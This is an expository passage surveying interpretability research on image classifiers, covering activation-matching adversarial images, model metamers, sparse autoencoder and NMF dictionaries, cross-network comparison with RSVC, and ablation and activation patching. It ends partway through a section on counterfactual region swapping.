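A picture of a car and a boat is at least an ordinary photograph. Researchers can also build images specifically to match the activations of an unrelated picture. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with two photographs, a source and a guide. They adjusted the source's pixels to bring its activation vector in one layer as close as possible to the guide's, without changing any colour value by more than a small amount δ:

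$$I_\alpha=\arg\min_{I}\;\lVert \varphi_k(I)-\varphi_k(I_g)\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert I-I_s\rVert_\infty<\delta$$

Here *Iₛ* is the source, *I_g* is the guide, *I_α* is the altered image, and φ*ₖ* gives the activations of layer *k*. The limit δ was usually 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the changes were almost invisible. In one example, the source showed a car and the guide showed a dog. The altered image still looked like the car, but its activations were almost identical to those of the dog image.

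Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. When activations were matched in the second fully connected layer for 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's class. It gave it the guide's class in 95% of cases, and other networks did so in 97% to 100%. The average distance between the altered image and the guide in the matched layer was 12% of the distance between the source and the guide. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours.

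Sabour and colleagues then checked whether the altered images had unusual activations. By two measures, the altered images' activation vectors fit in among those of the natural photographs closest to the guide. Researchers therefore can't rely on unusual activations to spot such images.

One possible explanation is that thousands of tiny pixel changes add up in the network's weighted sums. To test this, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image. The best images they could make this way still had about 80% of the original distance to the guide, so this adding up does not seem to be enough.

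Training doesn't explain the match either. In a CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, the altered images again came within 12% of the original distance, compared with 26% for ordinary random weights. The match between the car and the dog is therefore not evidence that the network learned to treat cars and dogs alike.

The method sometimes failed on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes were large enough to see. The matches are specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class, so running a suspicious pair through a second network is a useful check.

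### Images that look alike but have different activations

The same experiment also produced the reverse case, because the source and its altered copy look the same to people but have very different activations. Sabour and colleagues counted how many activations were above zero for both images, as a share of those above zero for either. They compared their own images with ones that they had altered only to get a wrong class label:

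| CaffeNet layer | Altered to match a guide's activations | Altered only to get a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| Second fully connected | 12% | 39% |

The two images' activations start out similar and diverge from layer to layer. Even when the only aim was to cause a wrong label, the images shared fewer than half of their active neurons in the last of these layers.

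*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar result for the last convolutional layer. Many images altered to mislead the classifier had activations further than expected from those of real photographs of their own class, and the great majority had activations much closer than expected to those of real photographs of the target class.

A low similarity score doesn't prove that two images differ in any way a person could see. In tests of invariance, the faint traces that an editing program leaves could change a neuron's response.

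People can also fail to notice much larger differences. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) studied when viewers judge a generated scene to be the same as the original. Smaller DreamSim distances predicted more "same" answers. Higher CLIP similarity did so only when the generated scene was based on where the viewer had looked, not on random places. DreamSim is therefore safer than CLIP for choosing pairs that look alike to people.

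### Excessive invariance

Invariance to changes that don't affect what a picture shows is useful, but it is excessive when a network's response stays the same even though the correct class has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a classifier that can run backwards, recovering the image from its output. The output has as many numbers as the image. For ImageNet, the first 1,000 are the class scores, and only these determine the predicted class.

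Jacobsen and colleagues took the class scores *zₛ* from one image and the unused numbers *z̃ₙ* from another, then ran the network *F* backwards to get a new image:

$$x_{\text{new}}=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n)$$

The new image looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 class scores as the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7% but higher than ResNet-50's 24.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues also produced approximate matches in an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting pixels step by step, as Sabour and colleagues had done.

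Only the class scores match in this experiment, because two different images can never have the same full output in a network that loses no information. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the unused numbers in the output, it predicted the class even better than the original class scores did. The network had represented what the picture showed but did not use all of that information in its class scores. Similarity in class scores is therefore much weaker evidence of shared content than similarity across a whole layer.

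Jacobsen and colleagues attribute similar activations for images with different content to the usual training objective, which rewards correct answers but not the use of every feature that could lead to them. They tested this on handwritten digits with one extra pixel, whose location indicated the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images, but its error rate rose to 73.8% when the researchers removed the pixel. The network had relied little on the digit's shape, so it could presumably respond alike to a 3 and an 8 with the extra pixel in the same place.

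Their remedy adds a second classifier trained to identify the digit from the unused numbers, while the main network is trained to make it fail. This pushes information about the digit into the class scores. In the invertible network, the error rate without the pixel fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

Adversarial training, a different remedy, can make the problem worse. It teaches a classifier to give the same answer when someone makes small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist such changes were more vulnerable to changes that alter the correct class but not the prediction. A small change sometimes alters what an image shows, and a classifier that has learned to ignore all small changes will miss it.

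### Model metamers

Sabour and colleagues required their images to look like the source. A more neutral test of what a layer preserves starts with random noise and adjusts it until its activations match a photograph's, with no requirement on appearance. The result is a model metamer, an image that differs from the photograph but produces nearly the same activations. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) found that people could recognise metamers made from early layers but not those made from deep layers.

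Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this on many more networks, using 400 photographs from 16 categories:

1. Record the activations *A* of one layer for a photograph.
2. Start from noise and adjust its pixels over 24,000 steps to reduce the relative difference ‖*A* − *A′*‖/‖*A*‖, where *A′* is the activation vector of the new image.
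3. Keep the image only if its match with the photograph falls outside the range for a million random pairs of images, on three different measures. The network must also put both images in the same category.
4. Show the image to a person for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and ask which of the 16 categories it belongs to. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people recognised about 89% of natural photographs. People's accuracy on metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last stages of all ten standard classifiers, including five trained on especially large datasets. Many of these metamers looked like noise, even though the activations they produced typically had a correlation close to 1 with those produced by the original photograph.

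Measured against the baseline from a million pairs, the matches were far too close to be due to chance, yet people could not see any shared content.

Networks trained without labels had the same problem, and so did networks trained to rely more on shape by altering the textures in their training pictures. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as photographs. This improvement is compatible with the 2019 result on excessive invariance, because that study looked for small changes to an existing image, whereas metamers start from noise and can end up far from any photograph.

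Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks, which usually failed to recognise those from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, people recognised the same metamers that other networks did. Much of the invariance therefore seems to be specific to the individual network rather than necessary for recognising objects.

If so, matching several networks at once should produce more recognisable images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that late-layer metamers from groups of convolutional networks could look natural and recognisable. Those from groups of vision transformers were neither natural nor recognisable. With adversarially trained transformers, the images looked natural but scored low for recognisability, so a natural appearance is not a reliable sign that an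 image has kept its content.

The metamer test can reveal a problem with a layer but cannot show that the layer is good. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that merely copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamers would be the original photographs.

### Does this matter for ordinary photographs?

One objection is that nobody encounters such images by accident. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) similarly describes adversarial noise as very unlikely to occur in natural images. Feather and colleagues also note that networks often judge natural images as people do but differ from people on unusual ones. Training on photographs does not fully determine how a network responds to other images.

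The objection is right that most studies need only the claim that photographs with matching activations in a particular dataset usually share visible content. A constructed image disproves only the stronger claim that any two images with matching activations do.

But the second claim depends on the dataset as well as the network. Suppose that 5% of the natural photographs in a collection show a cat alone and 0.1% show a car with a boat. If only these two kinds of photograph give (1, 1) in the two-neuron layer, the probability that a photograph with those activations shows a cat is 5/5.1, or 98%. In a collection of natural photographs from a ferry port, where 0.2% show a cat alone and 5% show a car with a boat, the same activations in the same network give a probability of only 4%.

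The objection also fails when researchers use images other than ordinary photographs. Synthetic images made to activate a neuron come from the same kind of pixel-by-pixel search as metamers. Edited photographs are closer to natural ones, but an automated system that tries many edits and keeps those with the strongest effect is also searching for unusual inputs.

Researchers can measure how often pairs of natural photographs with matching activations do not share the proposed content. They would randomly sample pairs above a chosen similarity score and ask people who have not seen the scores whether both pictures share that content. If people find it in every one of 300 independent pairs, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to pairs chosen in the same way from the same kind of photographs, so the ferry port would need its own sample.

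## Are learned directions a better unit of comparison than neurons?

In the three-neuron layer that responds to cats, cars and boats, pictures of a cat and a car falsely match on neuron A because both activate it. Each picture's activations are the sum of the patterns for the objects in it: (1, 1, 0) for a cat, (1, 0, 1) for a car and (0, 1, 1) for a boat. Comparing the pictures by these patterns removes the false match, because the cat and the car have no pattern in common.

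Dictionary learning searches for such patterns, called learned directions, when they are not known in advance. There is fairly good evidence that people recognise what a learned direction responds to more easily than what a neuron does. But unlike a neuron, which is part of the network, a learned direction also depends on the method used to find it, and two runs of the same method can find different directions.

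### Activations as coefficients times directions

Dictionary learning approximates each image's activation vector by a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the image. A picture of a car next to a boat has the activation vector (1, 1, 2), which is 0 times the cat direction plus 1 times each of the car and boat directions. The cosine similarity between the cat and the car is 0.5 when computed from neuron activations and 0 when computed from coefficients.

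One widely used method is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It solves

$$(Z^*,D^*)=\arg\min_{Z\ge 0,\;D\ge 0}\;\lVert A-ZD^{\mathsf T}\rVert_F$$

Here *A* has a row for each image and a column for each neuron, *Z* holds the coefficients, and each column of *D* is a direction. The double bars with the letter *F* stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, so the formula minimises the total error. No entry of *Z* or *D* may be negative, so directions cannot cancel each other. This suits layers with a rectifier, whose activations are never negative.

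*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods as the same problem with different constraints. K-means clustering allows each image only one direction, with a coefficient of 1. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles to each other. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) limit how many coefficients can be above zero for each image.

SAEs also compute the coefficients differently. NMF searches for the best coefficients for each image, but an SAE is a small network that calculates them in one step:

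$$z=h(Wa+c),\qquad a\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

The weights *W* and *c* are learned, and *h* is a rectifier or a rule that keeps only the largest few values (a "TopK" SAE). An SAE usually has several times as many directions as the layer has neurons, and its directions can have negative entries. Because an SAE can train on small batches, very large datasets are practical. Fel and colleagues used more than 250 million patch vectors from DINOv2 in each pass through ImageNet.

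A dictionary of learned directions can't distinguish two images that produce the same activations. In the two-neuron version of the example, an SAE trained to use few active directions would represent both the image of a cat and the image of a car with a boat as "cat".

### Do people find directions easier to recognise?

Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions in three online experiments. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed the checks for attention and completion time. Participants did a task from Borowski and colleagues, in which they looked at reference images and judged which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on directions.

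The researchers started from 80 neurons in each network and found one direction to compare with each neuron. They took the neuron's 300 top-activating images and applied NMF to the whole layer's activations for those images to get ten directions. They kept the direction that most often had the highest coefficient. They chose NMF over SAEs partly because it is more stable. SAEs can also learn directions with negative entries, which a layer with a rectifier cannot produce.

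| Network | Weak reference images | Learned directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Any category | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG-16 | Matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Participants did better with directions than with neurons in all three experiments. In the two experiments with matched categories, accuracy on directions was higher for deeper layers, with correlations of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG-16. Accuracy on neurons showed no reliable trend with depth.

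The way Colin and colleagues chose the directions limits what the comparison shows. Suppose 200 of a neuron's top 300 images show cats and 100 show cars. The chosen direction will probably be the one for cats, so participants see a gallery of cats instead of a mixture, and their accuracy rises. The experiments don't test whether the direction for cars is just as easy to recognise. They therefore show that a neuron's main theme is easier to recognise than the neuron itself, but leave open whether a typical direction from a dictionary of the whole layer is easy to recognise, which Colin and colleagues leave for future work.

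A direction could also be easy to recognise but irrelevant to the classifier. To check this, the researchers estimated how sensitive the class scores were to each neuron and direction. They found no significant difference between the two in ResNet-50, but the directions had slightly more influence in VGG-16.

### The category confound and its control

In the original version of the task, used for the table's first row, participants could sometimes succeed just by rejecting the theme of the weakly activating images. Colin and colleagues call this a semantic confound. In one trial, it was easy to tell that the neuron was not a monkey detector but hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common.

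To control for it, they looked up the ImageNet categories of the strong reference images, then searched the neuron's 400 least activating images for nine from the same categories. If they found fewer than nine, they moved up to broader categories in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. They found enough matching images for all but one of the units within four steps.

With the control, accuracy on ResNet-50 neurons fell by 2.6 percentage points, slightly more than the margin of error, while accuracy on directions rose by 1.6 points, within the margin. The advantage of directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the category shortcut does not explain it. If anything, the shortcut seems to have helped people more with neurons.

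Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and concluded that the control had only partly worked. One likely reason is that it used broader categories. If the strong images show one breed of dog and the weak images show other animals, participants can still tell the two sets apart by category.

### Which network is easier to understand?

The choice between neurons and directions can change which network seems easier to understand. In the automated test by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, which used neurons, VGG-16 scored 89.27% and ResNet-50 scored 87.40%. Colin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two networks when people judged neurons, but ResNet-50 scored higher when people judged directions, with 85.1% against 81.5% for VGG-16.

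Their explanation is that ResNet-50 has more superposition, which they infer from its lower alignment score (0.40 on average, compared with 0.45 for VGG-16). If so, testing single neurons would underestimate how easy ResNet-50 is to understand. This explanation is plausible, but two networks are too few to establish it, because they also differ in depth, design and accuracy.

### RSVC compares two networks through their directions

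Learned directions can also help identify what one network represents and another does not. Learning a dictionary for each network and looking for pairs of directions with correlated coefficients is simple, but it can miss parts that both networks represent. For example, one dictionary may have a single direction for a dog's ears and snout, while the other has a separate direction for each, so no pair would match well.

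In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) avoid this by predicting one network's directions from the other's neurons. They call the method RSVC and a learned direction a "concept".

1. **Extract.** For one category, take the images that the first network assigns to it. Cut each image into 16 patches, enlarge them to the network's input size and record the activations. Use dictionary learning to find ten directions.
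2. **Share the images.** Do the same for the second network, then pool the patches and compute both networks' coefficients for all of them.
3. **Predict.** Find weights *W* that predict the first network's coefficients *Z*₁ from the second network's activations *A*₂. A penalty pushes most weights to zero:

$$\min_W\;\frac1n\lVert A_2W-Z_1\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

4. **Correlate.** On held-out images, compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual coefficients of each direction.
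5. **Replace.** Put the predicted coefficients for one direction in place of the actual ones, rebuild the first network's activations and run its final classification step.

The replacement test is needed because a low correlation may not matter if the prediction is wrong only for patches where the coefficient has no effect on the class. Prediction loses some information even within one network, so Kondapaneni and colleagues compare the result with a baseline that predicts the coefficients from the first network's own activations.

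For directions important to the classifier, worse predictions of the coefficients led to larger changes in the class scores and changed the predicted class more often. For unimportant directions, replacing the coefficients had no effect on the class scores. Unlike setting a coefficient to zero, this test measures the effect of the particular difference between the two networks. But it applies only to activations rebuilt from ten directions, which leave out part of what the network computed.

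In the last layers, most directions had a correlation above 0.6 across networks, but a few important ones had low correlations. One ResNet-50 direction for the category "barbell" responded to hands lifting weights. Predictions of its activation from a small vision transformer were too high for close-ups of weight plates and too low for patches with people. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the transformer has no separate representation of hands lifting weights.

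### Planting a known difference

Nobody knows the correct answer in the barbell example, so Kondapaneni and colleagues also trained two bird classifiers with a difference they had planted. For the first, they added a pink square of 20 by 20 pixels to 70% of the training images of common eiders, a kind of duck, so the square helped to identify them. For the second, they added it to half of the training images of every species, so it didn't help to identify any.

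RSVC found a direction for the pink square in the first classifier. The correlation between its actual coefficients and those predicted from the second classifier was about 0. The correlations were high for two other directions, which seemed to respond to the duck's black and white plumage and to water. RSVC therefore detected the planted difference without also showing a large difference in these two directions.

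This is a favourable case, since the square is always the same colour and size and looks nothing like a bird. Every eider in the test images had the square, but RSVC could separate the square from the duck because only some patches of each image contained it. A property that fills the whole picture, such as haze, would be in every patch. Both classifiers were right on only about 34% of test images, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with more accurate networks and subtler differences.

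### Two directions can share their top images and little else

Researchers usually decide what a direction represents by looking at the images with the highest coefficients. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that this can mislead researchers who are comparing networks, because two directions can have the same top images but be uncorrelated on the rest.

For example, suppose two directions both have a coefficient of 10 for the same nine patches out of 800. On the other 791 patches, their coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 7. Galleries of the top nine patches would be identical, but the two directions' coefficients would have a correlation of only about 0.10 over all 800 patches.

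RSVC's prediction step makes such cases more likely because it minimises squared errors, which favours accuracy on the largest coefficients. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore show two additional galleries, one of patches where the prediction is much too high and one where it is much too low. Both exclude the ten patches with the highest actual coefficients. These galleries revealed the mistake about the barbells.

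Comparing two networks also requires knowing how much difference retraining alone would cause. Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned two vision transformers on bird images, one pretrained with the DINO method and the other with MAE. The two networks had an average correlation of 0.80. Two copies of the DINO network, fine-tuned with different random seeds, had an average correlation of 0.89. About half of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore appeared even when only the fine-tuning seed differed.

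### One dictionary for several networks

Another option is to learn one dictionary for all the networks at once. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images and text) and a vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier. Each network has its own encoder, which computes coefficients, and its own set of directions, but the coefficients have the same meaning for all of them. At each training step, the method picks one network *i* at random and uses its coefficients to reconstruct the activations of every network *j*:

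$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j}\big\lVert A^{(j)}-Z^{(i)}D^{(j)\mathsf T}\big\rVert_F$$

If coefficient 12 stands for curves in one network, it also has to help reconstruct the other networks' responses to the same images. The networks' directions therefore correspond without a later matching step. Thasarathan and colleagues report shared directions for colours, textures, parts and whole objects. Directions shared by more networks also tended to be more important for reconstructing the activations.

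Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards coefficients that work for every network. The method also found shared directions that did not appear in SAEs trained on each network separately. Separate training may have missed them, or joint training may have combined features that the networks represent differently. Predicting the shared coefficients from each network's neurons, as in RSVC, would not show which explanation is right, because the encoders already do so. A better test would change the property that a shared direction appears to represent in images and check whether its coefficient changes in every network.

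### Dictionaries vary with the random seed

All of these comparisons assume that the dictionary describes the network. If that is right, learning the dictionary again should give roughly the same directions. Fel and colleagues tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the directions from two runs one to one, as in one-to-one assignment of neurons, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs:

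$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_\pi\;\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(d_j,\,d'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here *k* is the number of directions and π is the pairing. For dictionaries of 2,000 directions learned from DINOv2, the results were as follows:

| Method | Stability | Variance in activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

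Fel and colleagues say that, as a first approximation, half of the TopK SAE's directions stay the same and half are new. An average of 0.54 could also result from moderate changes to nearly every direction. In either case, a researcher who named a direction in one run could not rely on finding it in another. Changing 5% or 10% of the training images had a similar effect.

The two variants of NMF are much more stable but explain less of the activations. The last method in the table, Fel and colleagues' own solution, requires each direction to be close to a weighted average of real activation vectors, to keep the directions near the data. To make this practical, it averages 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the vectors. In the published pseudocode, the directions start as cluster centres. Runs that use the same centres therefore start from the same directions, which probably contributes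 to this method's high stability.

Stability doesn't show that the directions are right, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Fel and colleagues also tested the methods on collages of four objects drawn from a known set of 9 to 20, checking how well a single coefficient predicted whether an object was present. On ResNet-50, the TopK SAE averaged 82% accuracy and the archetypal SAE 96%. The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because, if every object is equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20.

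SAEs for language models have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B. SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 30% of their directions. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

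### How the dictionary changes what two images share

Whether two images share any active directions can depend on the dictionary. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a red car gives activations (1, 0) and a red bus gives (1, 1). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficients are (1, 0) for the car and (1, 1) for the bus, so the images share the first direction. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), the coefficients are (1, 0) for the car and (0, 1) for the bus, so the images share no active direction. Both dictionaries reconstruct both images perfectly, but a method that penalizes the number of active directions would select the second.

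The number of directions matters for the same reason. A small dictionary might have one direction for red vehicles, while a larger one might have separate directions for red cars and red buses. When Kondapaneni and colleagues increased the number of directions per category from 10 to 20, reconstruction improved, but the number of directions that the other network could not predict rose disproportionately. A count of "unique" concepts is therefore hard to interpret without the dictionary size.

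A larger dictionary of learned directions doesn't always get closer to what the classifier uses. Fel and colleagues compared the directions with the final layer's weights for each class. For a vision transformer, the average alignment between a class and its closest TopK SAE direction rose from 0.13 with 512 directions to 0.29 with about 32,000, but for a ConvNeXt it stayed at 0.17.

### Readable directions from random networks

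People may also be able to name a direction that has nothing to do with what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe each direction from examples, then measured how well the description predicted when the direction was active. In many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models.

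The directions from the random models tended to respond to one word or word fragment in every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply preserve structure already in the text. Something similar could happen with images, since many neurons in an untrained ResNet-50 apparently respond to colour. But the experiment used only language models, so the size of the effect in image classifiers is unknown.

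In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language models and made the SAEs partly random. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The best partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on a similar test of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and an expected 0.50 for guessing.

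The 0.8 limit still leaves room for learning, because a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees and so acquire a large component in whatever direction is useful. When the researchers instead fixed the weights that determine when each direction is active, only about 30% of the directions scored above 0.7. The results show that high scores are weak evidence that the directions are right, but not that learning the directions is pointless.

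In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. Three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. An SAE's dictionary may therefore have no direction for a rare property that two photographs share, even if the network does.

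Choosing a dictionary by a standard quality measure does not solve the problem. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several such measures for SAEs on vision models, including reconstruction quality and sparsity. It also adapted the test of descriptions to image patches and checked the adapted test in a user study. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with this test.

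### Which directions can support a comparison?

Part of the disagreement between runs may be harmless, because two sets of directions, like two groups of neurons, can match as a whole even when no individual members match. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study of SAEs in which the unstable directions did not reappear individually, but the subspaces containing them did. The stable directions carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions.

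This suggests learning the dictionary several times and naming only the directions that recur. For the other directions, researchers can compare how much of each image's activation vector lies in the shared subspace, without claiming that any single direction in it has a meaning. As in other comparisons, they also need an untrained copy of the classifier as a baseline, and they should learn the dictionary from images other than the pairs under study.

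Comparing neurons doesn't require these precautions about seeds and dictionary size, because anyone with the network can examine the same neuron. When a neuron has a close match in other networks and a clear response across its whole range, replacing it with a learned direction adds choices without an obvious benefit. Directions are more useful where single neurons work badly, as in the deeper layers, where participants gained the most from them. The better choice can differ between features in the same layer.

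## How can one test whether the classifier uses a shared pattern?

Researchers can test whether the classifier uses a shared activation by removing it, or replacing it with its value for another image, and checking whether the class scores change. This test is needed because two images can produce similar activations in a neuron or along a learned direction that has no effect on the scores, for example because other neurons cancel its contribution.

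### Removing a neuron's activation

Removing a neuron, also called ablation, means fixing its output at one value, usually zero, for every image while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The snow neuron whose removal lowered accuracy on ski resorts was part of a larger experiment by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They separately removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and measured how much accuracy fell at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The four neurons whose removal reduced accuracy most responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

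| Neurons removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last row shows that the 20 neurons are nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured these accuracies on other images, so luck in choosing the neurons can't explain the result. Results for the other scenes were similar. Removing a scene's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average.

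Accuracy over all scenes fell from 53.3% to 52.6%, about as much as it would if the classifier completely stopped recognising five of the 365 scenes. So the 20 neurons probably matter to several other scenes too, as expected of neurons that respond to trees and houses.

These figures are averages over many photographs. To test whether the classifier uses a pattern that two particular images share, researchers can remove the neuron while running each image and compare how much each image's class score changes.

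### Do selective neurons matter more?

A neuron that responds mainly to one class seems likely to be important for recognising it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this idea with the following index:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for ladybirds and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

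Researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured how much worse the network's predictions became over the whole test set. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

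Overall accuracy understates the importance of neurons that matter for only a few classes. Suppose removing a neuron lowers accuracy on ladybirds, one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, by 50 percentage points and affects no other class. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.05 points. A neuron whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by 0.1 points would seem twice as important. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single neuron usually has little effect on overall accuracy but causes significant losses for some classes. When two ladybird pictures share an activation, the score for ladybirds is therefore a better test of whether the classifier uses it than overall accuracy is.

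*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing neurons can show whether selectivity affects a trained network, but not whether the network had to develop it. To test whether networks need selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos trained them with a penalty on class selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need selective neurons, and in some cases learning selectivity made them worse. An ordinary classifier may still use its selective neurons, even if it did not need to develop them.

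### Copying activations from one image to another

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another image instead of a fixed value. Researchers run the classifier on a source image and record the activations. They then run it on a second image, replace the chosen activation with the recorded one, and compute the remaining layers.

Testing whether the classifier uses a shared pattern requires a third image that lacks the pattern. If two images have the same activation value for a neuron, copying it from one to the other changes nothing, whether or not the classifier uses that neuron.

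Suppose a classifier gives lakes a positive score and fields a negative one. One neuron outputs 4 if there is water and 0 if there isn't. Another outputs 5 if there is a boat. A later neuron subtracts the boat neuron's activation from the water neuron's, applies a rectifier and adds the result to the score. Other neurons contribute the rest of the score.

| Picture | Water neuron | Score | Water neuron after copying | Score after copying |
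|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Boat on a lake | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Duck in a field | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

Copying the activation of 4 from the duck on the lake to the duck in the field raises the score from −2 to 2. The recovery score expresses this change as a share of the original difference between the two pictures:

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{source}}-s_{\text{baseline}}}=\frac{2-(-2)}{6-(-2)}=0.5$$

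The water neuron alone therefore recovers half of the difference. A recovery score of 0 means that copying had no effect, and 1 means that the third image now gets the source's score. The recovery score is negative if copying moves the prediction away from the source's score.

However, this result can't show whether the classifier uses the activation in both lake pictures, because the copied number is 4 whichever picture it comes from. Researchers also have to copy the activation from the field picture into each lake picture. This lowers the score of the duck on the lake from 6 to 2 but leaves the boat's score at 5, because the boat neuron already blocks the water neuron's contribution. The activation therefore affects the score in only one of the two lake pictures that share it.

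The third image should ideally form a counterfactual pair with the source, so that the difference in score comes mainly from the water. The recovery score is unstable when the two original scores are close, because its denominator is then near zero.

Using probabilities instead of scores can change the recovery considerably. Salazar and colleagues use probabilities and limit the recovery to between 0 and 1. If lakes and fields are the only two classes, scores of 6, −2 and 2 correspond to lake probabilities of about 99.8%, 11.9% and 88.1%, and the recovery is 0.87 instead of 0.5. Limiting the range would also make a patch that moved the prediction the wrong way look as if it had no effect.

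Two controls make the result easier to interpret. Copying the water neuron's activation from another picture without water should have no effect. Copying every activation in a layer should give a recovery of exactly 1, as long as no information bypasses the layer. If it doesn't, the code probably has an error.

### Swapping regions until the predicted class changes

Researchers can also copy all neurons' activations at one position to find which part of an image would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. Goyal, Wu and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) with a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species. The network's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions, each with a vector of 512 activations.

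1. Take a picture *x* of one species and a picture *y* that the classifier assigns to another species.
2. Try copying the vector at each position of *y* to each position of *x*. There are 49 × 49, or 2,401, possible swaps.
3. Keep the swap that most increases the score of the other species.
4. Repeat until the classifier predicts the other species.

The activation vector at position *p* is then

$$\tilde a_p=(1-m_p)\,a_p(x)+m_p\,a_{\pi(p)}(y)$$

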